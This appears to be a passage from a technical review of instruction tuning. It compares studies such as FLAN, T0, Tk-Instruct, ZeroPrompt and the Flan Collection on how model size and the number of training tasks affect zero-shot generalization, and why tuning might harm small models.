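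All the tests so far were in English. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) extended the method to two multilingual families, the decoder-only BLOOM and mT5, a multilingual T5, and named the tuned versions BLOOMZ and mT0. After tuning on English tasks with English prompts, the models could perform tasks in other languages that had appeared only in pretraining. Adding tasks in other languages improved the results further, including in English. The models could also do some tasks in languages that the developers had never deliberately included in any training data. The researchers conjecture that tuning teaches skills that depend on neither the task nor the language. These results support the view that decoder-only models can generalize from instruction tuning as encoder-decoders do, but findings about whole model families don't show at what size generalization begins.

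### Which differences from FLAN matter

| | FLAN size comparison | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Causal decoder | Encoder-decoder |
| Pretraining | Text prediction | Masked, then text prediction |
| Datasets in tuning | About 40 | 39 |
| Tokens in tuning | About 0.25 billion | About 12.8 billion |
| Learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.001 |
| Prompts for the base model | GPT-3's | Same as for the tuned model |
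| Version tested | Last | Best on held-in validation data |

The first explanation Sanh and colleagues offered for the discrepancy was a difference in architecture and pretraining. The controlled comparison confirms that these affect the size of the gain, since the six models ranged from 45.8% to 60.6% after identical tuning. But they cannot by themselves explain why tuning harmed FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model, because a smaller model with the same architecture and kind of pretraining improved. Other successes with small models don't settle the question. Tk-Instruct and Flan-T5, two later families of tuned models, also start from T5, and OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, though decoder-only, had preference training as well.

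**Prompt variety.** Using more prompts per dataset also improved T0, accounting for about 5 of the 19 points at 11 billion parameters. Since T0 gained even with a single prompt per dataset, FLAN's lack of variety within each dataset is unlikely to have turned a gain into a loss. The style of the prompts could still matter, because even T0's single prompts came from a more varied collection.

**Amount of tuning.** T0's Hugging Face description lists 12,200 training steps, each with 1,024 sequences of up to 1,024 input tokens. That comes to about 12.8 billion tokens, roughly 50 times FLAN's 0.25 billion. If long training by itself destroyed a small model's ability to generalize, T0 should have suffered more than FLAN.

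Sanh and colleagues may have avoided damage from overtraining by choosing the checkpoint that did best on held-in validation data. But Gong and colleagues simply tested the last checkpoint after 125,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens if the batches were as large as in pretraining. Overtraining therefore looks like a weak explanation for FLAN's result, although it may still harm models tuned on narrower data, such as the yes/no questions in the experiment by Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues.

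The opposite explanation, that FLAN's small models were tuned too little, is harder to dismiss. They may have learned the held-in tasks quickly but needed many more examples to follow unfamiliar instructions. None of these studies varied the number of tuning tokens while holding the rest of the procedure fixed, so this explanation is only plausible.

T0's learning rate was about 33 times FLAN's. Both teams used the Adafactor optimizer, which can scale each step to the size of the parameters, so the rates are comparable only if both teams configured it the same way. Wang, Roberts and colleagues used T0's rate for all their models. Their results show that this rate works for a 4.8-billion-parameter decoder, but don't show whether a lower rate would have failed.

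They did test dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training and so discourages a close fit to the training examples. T0's procedure uses a dropout rate of 10%. Without dropout, every architecture did worse on held-out tasks. Wei and colleagues don't mention dropout when describing their tuning procedure. If they used none, that would have reduced their gains. However, the controlled comparison found a similar effect for all architectures and did not examine different model sizes.

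T0 and FLAN were evaluated differently. T0's base model received unfamiliar instructions and scored near chance, while FLAN's received prompts in a style that suits text prediction. FLAN's held-out tasks also included trivia questions with free-form answers, while all of T0's have fixed options. Tuning could make a small model better at choosing among options but worse at recalling facts, so the same model could show a gain on T0's test and a loss on FLAN's.

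That leaves the tuning procedure and the way of measuring the gain as possible explanations for the harm at 8 billion parameters. A good way to separate them would be to tune the 4.8-billion-parameter causal decoder on FLAN's data for 0.25 billion tokens and score it on both sets of held-out tasks. This would show whether FLAN's procedure harms a model that T0's procedure improves.

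## How model size and the number of training tasks together determine the gain

T0 and the models in FLAN's size comparison each learned from about 40 datasets, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of having more. Wei and colleagues tested that effect separately, holding out the same three clusters as in their size comparison. They tuned on the cluster with the most tasks, then on the two with the most, and so on up to all seven. The average held-out score rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven.

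Each added cluster brought more datasets as well as a new kind of task, so the effect of having more datasets can't be separated from the effect of having more varied tasks. Wei and colleagues also added the clusters in only one order, so they could not say which cluster helped most. By 2023, four other teams had tuned models on much larger collections of about 750 to 1,850 training tasks.

### The log-linear relation

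Wang and colleagues trained their Tk-Instruct models on up to 757 English tasks and tested them on 119 English tasks from held-out categories. They removed any training task built from the same source dataset as a test task. The prompts contained a definition of the task and two worked examples, so these results are not zero-shot.

They varied one factor at a time. With T5-3B, the 3-billion-parameter T5, the score rose by about the same amount each time they multiplied the number of training tasks by a given factor. With the full training set, it rose in the same way with model size, over five versions of T5 from about 80 million to 11 billion parameters. The two trends together suggest a log-linear relation:

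score = a + b·log N + c·log T

As before, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of training tasks, while a sets the overall level. If the logarithms are to base 2, doubling the number of parameters adds b points and doubling the number of tasks adds c. Four of the published scores are enough to estimate b and c roughly.

| Base model | Parameters | Training tasks | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
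| T5-Large | 0.77 billion | 757 | 48.0 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 128 | 48.4 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 757 | 54.3 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 757 | 62.0 |

T5-Large nearly matched T5-3B, which has 3.9 times its parameters, because T5-Large was trained on 757 tasks and T5-3B on 128. When both were trained on 757 tasks, T5-3B scored 6.3 points more. The difference in size is 1.96 doublings, so each doubling of parameters added about 3.2 points (b). Going from 128 to 757 tasks is 2.56 doublings and added 5.9 points to T5-3B's score, so each doubling of tasks added about 2.3 points (c). Doubling the model's size therefore added about as much as multiplying the number of tasks by 2.6.

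These estimates predict 60.3 for the 11-billion-parameter model, 1.7 points below its actual score, which is reasonably close given that they did not use that score. They also imply that T5-Large would need about 5,000 tasks to reach the 54.3 that T5-3B achieved with 757.

Extra examples of the same tasks helped little. The score leveled off at 64 examples per task, or about 48,000 in total, and Wang and colleagues warn that more would risk overfitting to the training tasks.

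The formula describes the tuned score, not the gain from tuning. With the same prompts, the untuned 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 30.2, barely above the 28.5 from copying the answer to one of the worked examples. Tuning therefore added almost 32 points at that size. If the smaller untuned models scored no higher than this, T5-Large gained at least 17 points, even though it has less than a tenth as many parameters as the largest FLAN model that tuning harmed.

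The relation also implies that a size threshold can move. Suppose the base score rises with size too, as a₀ + b₀·log N. The gain is then

G = (a − a₀) + (b − b₀)·log N + c·log T

Setting G to zero gives the threshold N*:

log N* = (a₀ − a − c·log T) / (b − b₀)

If tuned scores rise faster with model size than base scores do (b > b₀), each doubling of the number of tasks T lowers the threshold by c/(b − b₀) doublings of N. With c at 2.3 and an invented value of 1 for b − b₀, doubling the tasks would cut the threshold to about a fifth of its previous value. A threshold measured with 40 tasks therefore may not hold for 1,800.

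This derivation assumes that added tasks help every model equally. The capacity conjecture predicts that they should instead make a small model worse.

### The dispute over whether size still matters

In *ZeroPrompt*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) came to a different view of model size. They combined 80 public Chinese language tasks with over 1,000 from the products of their company, Recurrent AI. For their main experiment, they trained encoder-decoder models on 20 to 800 of the company's tasks and tested them on others. The table gives the average scores for three model sizes, with the number of training examples per class in each column heading.

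| Parameters | 100 tasks, 128 examples | 80 tasks, 1,280 examples | 800 tasks, 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 70.5 | 82.5 | 87.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 84.0 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| 12 billion | 84.8 | 88.7 | 89.4 |

The largest model led the smallest by 14.3 points with 100 training tasks, but by only 2.1 points with 800. Xu and colleagues conclude that adding tasks can be an efficient alternative to enlarging the model, and that size has "less impact" when the number of tasks is extremely large. On this view, given enough tasks, the smallest model performs nearly as well as the largest with a thirtieth of the training compute.

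Wang and colleagues say their own results contradict this claim, which they quote more strongly as size having "little impact". In their experiments, each larger T5 model was clearly better, even when trained on all 757 tasks.

The two tests left very different amounts of room for improvement. Xu and colleagues list individual scores for ten of the company's test tasks. RoBERTa-large, a language model they trained separately on labeled examples of each task, averages about 90% on these ten. Their own 1.5-billion-parameter model averages 89.2% without any such examples, so a larger model could hardly show an advantage. Tk-Instruct had much more room to improve. Its largest version scored 62.0, while a T5 of the same size trained directly on the test tasks scored 74.3.

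The company's test tasks also resembled its training tasks, since both came from the same six types. One type contributed 268 tasks to training and 77 to testing. Under the stricter definition that Wei and colleagues used, the test tasks would not count as unseen, because they are new datasets of familiar types. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion holds only if training and test tasks are somewhat similar. When they held out two of the six types, adding training tasks still helped considerably, but the average score on public datasets did not rise steadily.

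ZeroPrompt's figures also show that part of the apparent benefit of more tasks came from having more examples. The smallest model gained 16.8 points when it went from 100 tasks to 800, but it gained 12.0 of those points with only 80 tasks that each had ten times as many examples. With the same total number of examples, 800 tasks beat 80 by 4.8 points for the smallest model, 3.0 for the middle one and 0.7 for the largest. The benefit of more examples partly conflicts with the plateau at 64 examples that Wang and colleagues found, but they tested only a 3-billion-parameter model, and the benefit in ZeroPrompt was by far the largest at 0.4 billion.

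ZeroPrompt therefore supports only the narrower claim that a small model can come close to the best score available if it is trained on enough similar tasks. Google's Flan-PaLM results suggest a limit to how far more training tasks can make up for smaller size on harder tests. Chung and colleagues (2022) tuned PaLM models of up to 540 billion parameters on as many as 1,836 tasks. Most of the gain came from the first 282 tasks, and the untuned 540-billion-parameter model still outscored the tuned 8-billion-parameter one.

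### From 16 to 1,531 tasks at 30 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues tuned only encoder-decoder models. Iyer and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks, but with a decoder-only model, the 30-billion-parameter OPT. They drew random sets of tasks, each containing all the smaller sets, and tuned the model for 2,000 steps on each. The table averages their zero-shot results over the categories at each degree of novelty. Each column covers different tests, so results can be compared only within a column.

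| Training tasks | New categories | New tasks in familiar categories | New examples of training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34.4 | 14.9 | 44.0 |
| 64 | 40.0 | 21.1 | 45.1 |
| 256 | 46.1 | 26.9 | 44.4 |
| 1,024 | 53.5 | 37.1 | 44.9 |
| 1,531 | 54.5 | 37.3 | 44.2 |

On new categories, each fourfold increase in tasks added 6 to 7 points, a nearly log-linear trend. Scores on the training tasks hardly changed, so at this size, learning 1,500 other tasks did not noticeably interfere with the tasks the model had to retain. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average score on new categories rose from 61.3 to 72.7 at 1,024 tasks, then fell to 70.7 with the full set.

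Iyer and colleagues also added whole categories, starting with those that contain the most tasks, but this made much less difference. The zero-shot average on new categories was 52.4 with four training categories, 51.0 with 16, 52.1 with 64 and 54.5 with all 93. With five worked examples, the average fell slightly, from 71.9 to 70.7. Among individual results, the zero-shot score for grammar correction rose from 65.6 to 85.4, while the score for word analogies fell from 32.5 to 13.5.

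The average probably stayed flat because the first four categories already contained 673 tasks. Adding the other 89 categories only slightly more than doubled the number of tasks, which should add between 3 and 4 points by the trend in the table. The actual change was 2.1 points. This suggests that the number of tasks mattered at least as much as the number of categories, although the largest categories are broad and may themselves contain considerable variety.

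In a separate comparison, Iyer and colleagues tuned OPT models of three sizes on the whole collection and tested them on 14 standard datasets. The last column is calculated from their scores and leaves out the entailment datasets RTE and CB.

| Parameters | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Gain | Gain without RTE and CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 54.4 | 56.9 | +2.5 | −0.2 |
| 30 billion | 59.2 | 66.3 | +7.1 | +1.7 |
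| 175 billion | 61.4 | 68.2 | +6.8 | +3.9 |

The smallest model's entire gain comes from the two entailment datasets. On the other twelve, tuning made almost no difference at 1.3 billion parameters and helped more at each larger size. In the FLAN result, the benefit also grew with model size, but tuning clearly hurt the small models. The datasets include question answering, a category that also appeared in the tuning data, so this is a weaker test of generalization than the one Wei and colleagues used. Iyer and colleagues also trained the smallest model with the same settings as the 30-billion-parameter one, and those settings may not have suited it.

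With 32 worked examples in the prompt, the gains were −0.3, +3.9 and +0.4 points. A longer prompt could therefore provide much of what tuning added at 175 billion parameters.

### Whether added tasks help small models less

In the log-linear formula, doubling the number of tasks is worth c points at every size. A further term would allow the benefit to vary:

score = a + b·log N + c·log T + d·(log N × log T)

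If d is positive, large models benefit more from added tasks, and if it is negative, small models do. To measure this effect, a study has to vary model size and the number of tasks in combination.

In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned each of five sizes of T5 on random sets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on the full collection of 1,836 (they also give this total as 1,873). Every set included the same eight tasks, so the researchers could see how well the models retained them. They tested generalization on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from law to physics.

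MMLU scores rose log-linearly with the number of tasks. Every model did best with the full collection except T5-Small (about 80 million parameters), whose scores peaked with fewer tasks and then declined. Longpre and colleagues infer that even T5-Base, the next size up at about 250 million parameters, may not have exhausted its capacity.

A decline in T5-Small would fit the idea that too many tasks overwhelm a small model. But T5-Small has about a hundredth of the parameters of FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model, and T5-Base was still improving at more than 40 times as many tasks as FLAN's size comparison used. If extra tasks do harm below a certain model size, these results put that size far below 8 billion parameters for T5. T5-Small's peak may also just reflect small differences between runs, because a very small model is unlikely to score much above the 25% that guessing gets on MMLU.

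Held-in scores instead peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though the decline came later and was less steep in larger models. Added tasks apparently did compete with the eight that the researchers tracked, but less so as size increased. MMLU scores kept rising while held-in scores fell, so a model can lose some skill at familiar tasks and still get better at unfamiliar ones. FLAN's small models, by contrast, had improved at familiar tasks and got worse at unfamiliar ones.

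ZeroPrompt suggests that d is negative, since going from 100 to 800 training tasks added 16.8 points to the smallest model's score but only 4.6 to the largest model's. Floor and ceiling effects could explain why this differs from the Flan Collection. T5-Small had too little ability for extra tasks to show much benefit on MMLU, while the largest ZeroPrompt model had almost no room to improve. Neither result establishes that the benefit of extra tasks depends on model size in general. A better test would use tasks on which every model scores well above guessing and well below the maximum.

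### The unequal value of tasks

The formula counts every task equally, an assumption that fails badly in comparisons between different collections. Longpre and colleagues tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on several of them. The model scored 41.4% on zero-shot MMLU after tuning on the 62 datasets that Wei and colleagues used for FLAN, and 35.6% after tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions, which has about 1,600 tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 difficult tasks from BIG-bench, it scored 28.1% with the FLAN datasets and 10.4% with Super-NaturalInstructions. With the full Flan Collection, which includes both, it scored 50.3% on MMLU and 26.2% on BIG-Bench Hard.

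FLAN's data alone probably doesn't explain why instruction tuning harmed Wei and colleagues' smaller models. Longpre and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5, an encoder-decoder model, on data from the same 62 datasets, and it scored well above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. This evidence isn't conclusive, because they also tuned on question-answering datasets and list no score for the untuned T5.

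Tasks differ in value partly because their instructions take different forms. Super-NaturalInstructions defines each task in 57 words on average, whereas FLAN's instructions average about eight. When Wang and colleagues tested the 11-billion-parameter T0 on prompts from Super-NaturalInstructions, it scored 32.3, only 2.1 points above its base model. The same tuning had raised the average by 19.3 points on T0's own tests. Wang and colleagues suspect that T0 did poorly because their instructions were very different in style from its training prompts. A model may therefore learn from dozens of tasks without learning to follow instructions in an unfamiliar style.

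Training methods can matter as much as the number of tasks. When Longpre and colleagues left out the reversed versions of tasks, the MMLU score of their 3-billion-parameter model fell from 50.3% to 41.7%. With every improvement included, that model slightly outscored the 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML (49.1%), even though about 94% of OPT-IML's tasks also appear in the Flan Collection. Differences in pretraining and architecture may also explain part of this result. The constants a, b and c therefore apply only to one family of models tuned with one collection and one procedure. Longpre and colleagues caution against expecting further gains from adding tasks beyond 1,800 without attention to diversity and quality.

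### Whether generalization requires a minimum variety

A smooth average can hide abrupt changes in individual tasks. In the experiment by Iyer and colleagues, the zero-shot score on cause-and-effect questions was 21.2 with 64 training tasks and 51.2 with 256. On MMLU, the score stayed near chance up to 256 training tasks, where it was 27.2%, and reached 38.5% with 1,024. Scores on word analogies showed no clear trend. If a minimum number of training tasks is needed, it seems to vary by skill.

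Some of these jumps may come from learning the answer format more than from learning the skill. Several of the cause-and-effect tests ask for a choice between two options, so a model that just names one of them will be right about half the time. A score of 21.2 suggests that the model often failed to give an acceptable answer. Chance could also play a part. Iyer and colleagues drew only one random set of tasks of each size, so a jump could occur because the larger set happened to include a closely related task.

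For reasoning problems, the kind of training data can matter more than the number of tasks. The zero-shot ROUGE-L score on two held-out reasoning datasets stayed below 5 whether the model had trained on 16 tasks or 1,531. When Iyer and colleagues devoted 1% of the training mixture to datasets with written-out reasoning, the score rose from 2.4 to 31.3. The reference answers probably include the reasoning steps, so much of the rise may come from learning to write out such steps.

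Dylan Zhang, Justin Wang and François Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, looked for a minimum variety under more controlled conditions. They trained models to follow instructions for rewriting strings of symbols, so they could precisely vary the number and kind of instructions. The models generalized to unseen instructions only when the training data was diverse enough across domains of meaning. Adding variety within a few domains did not produce reliable generalization. In experiments with practical data, a more diverse dataset gave better results than a less diverse one of the same size.

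This appears to conflict with the finding that OPT performed almost as well when trained on four task categories as on 93. But a category such as question answering can cover medicine, sport and history, so four categories of language task may span many domains in the sense of *Only-IF*. The base models also differ. A model that has already learned from a large body of text may need instruction data mainly to bring out existing abilities, whereas rewriting strings under arbitrary rules requires more new learning.

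All five FLAN models trained on the same tasks, so too little task variety cannot by itself explain the threshold. About 40 tasks were varied enough for the 68-billion-parameter model to generalize, so if they were not varied enough for the 8-billion-parameter model, the variety a model needs must depend on its size.

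## Why instruction tuning could hurt a small model and help a large one

All five models in the FLAN size comparison trained on the same tasks with the same settings, yet tuning harmed the three smaller ones and helped the two larger ones. Researchers have offered four kinds of explanation. The training tasks may fill a small model's capacity. Tuning may overwrite what the model learned in pretraining. Tuning may only bring out abilities that the base model already has, and a weak model has few of them. Or small models may learn the answer formats of the training tasks without learning to follow instructions.

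Full capacity and overwriting can directly explain why instruction tuning makes a small model worse. Missing abilities and format learning more easily explain why a small model doesn't improve. They need a further assumption to explain why it gets worse.

### Filling the model's capacity

Wei and colleagues proposed that the tuning tasks can fill whatever capacity pretraining has left in a model's parameters. After that, the model would improve on those tasks only by losing something else, such as its skill at other tasks.

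If this explanation is right, adding tasks should do more harm to a small model of fixed size. But in the Flan Collection, T5-Base was still improving at 1,836 tasks, even though it has about a thirtieth as many parameters as FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model.

A rough calculation also suggests that learning 40 tasks takes little capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho et al., 2026) cites estimates that modern decoder-only models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model could store 16 to 32 billion bits. FLAN's tuning run covered about 246 million tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, so each token needs at most 15 bits. Storing the whole run word for word would take at most 3.7 billion bits, less than a quarter of the lower estimate. The 422-million-parameter model could not have stored that much, but learning a task doesn't require memorizing its examples.

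The calculation leaves out what the model stored during pretraining, which can matter a great deal. Marek and colleagues pretrained models of 6 million parameters on a mixture of English and Spanish, then tuned them on Spanish with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but one pretrained on 17,000 could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English. Adjusting the penalty only shifted the balance between the two languages.

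FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model falls between these cases, at about 310 tokens per parameter if it was trained once on its whole pretraining collection. (This uses the 2.49 trillion tokens that Wei and colleagues report, somewhat fewer than Austin and colleagues give.) The model's capacity may have been fairly full, but if so, pretraining had used most of it. Researchers could test this by tuning copies of the model saved early and late in pretraining, because tuning should hurt the later copies more.

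### Overwriting what pretraining taught

A model can also lose an old skill while it still has room for a new one. Each tuning step uses the gradient to adjust the parameters and lower the loss on the current examples. Many of the same parameters serve other skills, but the loss does not measure those skills, so nothing corrects any damage to them. In a larger model, the sets of parameters that different skills rely on can overlap less, so the same step may do less harm.

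Marek and colleagues demonstrated overwriting in a model of only 2 million parameters. They trained it on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. They then repeated the training with replay, mixing in examples of earlier tasks that the model itself had generated, and it kept all four skills. The model therefore had enough capacity for all four tasks, so a lack of capacity can't explain the losses in the first run.

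If overwriting explains the harm, smaller steps and replay should reduce it, and in these experiments they did. Lower learning rates reduced forgetting, but with diminishing returns, and they required more steps. The test closest to instruction tuning used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter model from Meta. Training it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a hardware description language, lowered its average accuracy on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. Penalizing changes in its predictions on replayed text prevented almost all of this loss. Ordinary training on another model's pretraining text made the loss worse, so simply mixing in pretraining text is not a reliable remedy.

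Marek and colleagues found that among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, with or without replay, although replay made more difference than size. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports a similar trend in much larger models that were trained further on a small dataset. Averaged over nine test categories, the forgetting score falls from 7.8 at 7 billion parameters to 5.6 at 14 billion and 4.1 at 32 billion. However, these models had already been instruction-tuned, and a forgetting score alone does not show whether a model became better or worse overall.

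T0 doesn't fit this explanation well, because its 3-billion-parameter model still improved after much longer tuning at a higher learning rate. A partial answer is that the base model scored near chance, so it had little measurable skill to lose.

### Interference with rare tasks in OLMo models

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, examine in detail how size could reduce interference, although they study pretraining and not instruction tuning. Their theory describes a simplified network of width N, which can represent N features, each useful for one task. The utility of a feature is

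u = π × λ

where π is the task's share of the training data and λ is the amount by which the feature reduces the error on that task. The best solution for the network keeps the N features with the highest utility.

Suppose that a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare task 5% (invented shares), and that each task's features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. Multiplying share by strength gives the common task's features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's best feature a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features learns only the common task's, while one with room for five also learns the rare task's best feature. The smaller network may briefly learn that feature from an example of the rare task, but later examples of the common task overwrite it.

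Huang and colleagues tested these ideas by pretraining OLMo language models at five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They used up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text and inserted examples of two artificial tasks. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock. The examples appeared at frequencies ranging from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. The researchers held out half of the possible examples so they could distinguish learning the task from memorizing its answers.

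Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. The models also learned the comparison task less well when the researchers delivered the same total number of examples in larger, less frequent groups. This fits the idea that the models lost part of what they had learned between groups.

To measure interference directly, Huang and colleagues selected neurons heavily involved in the comparison task. They used cosine similarity to compare the direction in which ordinary text pushed these neurons' parameters with the direction that would improve performance on the task. A cosine similarity of zero means the two directions are unrelated. The 1-billion-parameter model averaged almost exactly zero, with a spread of 0.02. The 20-million-parameter model averaged 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, because ordinary text kept disturbing the neurons the task relied on.

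During instruction tuning, the tuning tasks become the common data, and most other skills are absent. If the same reasoning applies, a large model soon fits the tuning tasks so well that further training steps make only small changes and disturb little else, while training keeps making large corrections to a small model. Huang and colleagues did not test this. Their largest model also has only half as many parameters as FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model, so their results can't show where a size threshold for instruction tuning would lie.

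### Bringing out abilities the base model already has

A base model may be able to do a task but respond to an instruction by continuing the text in some other way. Tuning then only has to make a proper answer more probable. The gain will be large if the model has a lot of unexpressed ability and close to zero if it has none. If this explanation is right, a small amount of tuning data will be enough, and tuning on other tasks will not give a model a skill it lacks.

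*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. Crowd workers generally preferred its answers to those of a same-size LLaMA tuned on 52,000 examples, and rated them at least as good as GPT-4's for 43% of prompts. On 20 prompts with no related example in the training data, 80% of its answers met the prompt's requirements. Zhou and colleagues take this as strong support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people.

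LIMA does not show that a small model would fail. Zhou and colleagues also managed to tune a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, although using at least 2,000 gave more stable results. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such successes show only that simple methods work to a certain degree and do not fully establish the hypothesis.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found more direct evidence in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that base models already connect instructions with responses. They tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA's responses with the instructions removed. In comparisons judged by a language model, the resulting model won 43.3% of the time against an ordinary instruction-tuned version, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4% of the time. Because the tuning data contained no instructions,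 the model must have learned to connect them with responses during pretraining. Tuning on poems alone raised the win rate to 22.9%, but tuning on chess games did not help.

Hewitt and colleagues also checked whether a model gives an instruction's real response a higher probability than a response to a different instruction. The base Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model.

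This seems to conflict with FLAN's control experiment, in which tuning on inputs and targets without instructions barely changed the 137-billion-parameter model's average. The targets may explain the difference. LIMA's responses are full answers in a consistent style, whereas many of FLAN's targets are short labels, from which a model can learn little about how to answer a different kind of request.

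A base model with 7 billion parameters can therefore have plenty of ability for instruction tuning to bring out. This counts against the claim that models below FLAN's threshold have none, although Llama 2 is newer than LaMDA-PT and may be more capable for its size. Hewitt and colleagues report results for only two models, both with 7 billion parameters. Their ranking test requires no tuning, so researchers could easily run it on base models of many sizes.

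A base model's score with ordinary prompts poorly predicts what it can do after tuning. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studied OpenLLaMA models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at many points during pretraining. With worked examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter models stayed close to chance on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Tuning on the task itself raised weaker models above chance, and more tuning data did the same for still weaker ones.

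Snell and colleagues leave open whether the tuning revealed an existing ability or helped the models acquire it sooner. They also tested each model on the task it had trained on, so their results don't measure generalization to held-out tasks.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much information it takes to adapt a model. They searched for the shortest program that would bring a base model to a given score. The program could contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the parameters. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough to bring the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without adaptation, the base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

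On the same task, the score of the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 stopped rising only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself at 16 bits per parameter. This fits the idea that smaller models have less existing ability to bring out. But on a test of instruction following, models of all three sizes reached their best scores with programs only slightly larger than 1.25 megabytes. The measured lengths are upper limits because shorter programs may exist. The models also differ in their pretraining.

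Missing abilities could explain why instruction tuning would fail to improve FLAN's small models, but they could not by themselves explain why it would make them worse. A loss would also require that the GPT-3-style prompts had already brought out most of what the small base models could do, and that tuning then damaged some of it.

### Learning formats instead of reading instructions

In a classification task, a model can improve a lot just by learning which answers are permitted. It can also learn to recognize a training task by how its inputs look, without using the instruction. If a model learns only these shortcuts, its answers to a new kind of task will be well-formed but often wrong, and it may give a label where the question asks for a fact. If small models learn this way and large ones do not, changing the meaning of an instruction should affect large models more.

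Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested T0 on RTE with proper, misleading and irrelevant instructions. One moderately misleading instruction was to judge whether one sentence paraphrased the other, and one extremely misleading instruction was to judge whether the text was sports news. The table shows whether T0 scored significantly better zero-shot with proper instructions than with each alternative.

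| Model | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Irrelevant | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 3B | No | No | No | Yes |
| T0, 11B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| T0++, 11B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The larger T0 responded more to the meaning of the instructions, as the format explanation predicts. However, T0++, which is the same size but was tuned on more datasets, did even better, so model size was not the only influence. Even T0++ scored 78% when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. It would have scored about 53% if it had judged grammar. A very large size does not guarantee attention to instructions either. With 16 training examples in the prompt, GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters did about equally well with proper, misleading and irrelevant instructions.

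Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, altered the instructions during training as well. They tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 on Super-NaturalInstructions, but reduced the definitions of classification tasks to a list of permitted answers and deleted most other definitions. The model did almost as well as one tuned with the full definitions. But its prompts also contained two worked examples, so it could have inferred the task from those.

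A comparison with random guessing shows how much a correct format can contribute to accuracy. Tuning on one example per task increased the share of classification answers in a permitted form from 27% to 97%, and the share of correct answers from 12.8% to 43%. Choosing randomly among the permitted answers gives 42.6%. With 200 examples per task, the model reached 52%, so by then it had learned more than the format.

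Kung and Peng repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Simplified definitions lowered its scores by only about 3 points, compared with gains of more than 30 points from tuning. Alpaca, a version of the same model tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, relied on definitions much more. Removing them from tasks that require free text lowered its score from 44.4 to 34.8. Kung and Peng tested no model above 7 billion parameters, so the results do not show whether larger models make more use of instructions.

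Format problems can also hide real ability. T0's overall score on Super-NaturalInstructions rose from 32.3 to 40.7 when Kung and Peng restricted its classification answers to the permitted labels. Its accuracy on the classification tasks rose from 34.0% to 51.3%, well above guessing.

Learning which answers are permitted cannot explain T0's gains on its own tests, because rank classification already limits the choice to those answers. The 3-billion-parameter T0 still did much better than guessing on several held-out datasets, so it had learned something that helped it choose the correct answer.

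Learning answer formats could have harmed FLAN's small models if it led them to answer trivia questions with short labels. Their performance should then have dropped most on questions with free-form answers, but Wei and colleagues did not publish the small models' results by task.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A good test would use one family of decoder-only base models, including several sizes between 8 and 68 billion parameters. Researchers would repeat FLAN's tuning at each size, give the base and tuned models the same prompts, and measure scores on held-out tasks throughout training. At a size where tuning lowered these scores, they would make the following changes one at a time.

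| Explanation | Change | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Full capacity | Tune on 10 tasks instead of 40, for the same number of steps | Less harm |
| Overwriting | Penalize changes in predictions on replayed text | Harm mostly disappears, and held-in scores still improve |
| Missing abilities | Tune briefly on a held-out task itself | Score on that task stays near chance |
| Format learning | Test the tuned model with misleading instructions | Score hardly changes |

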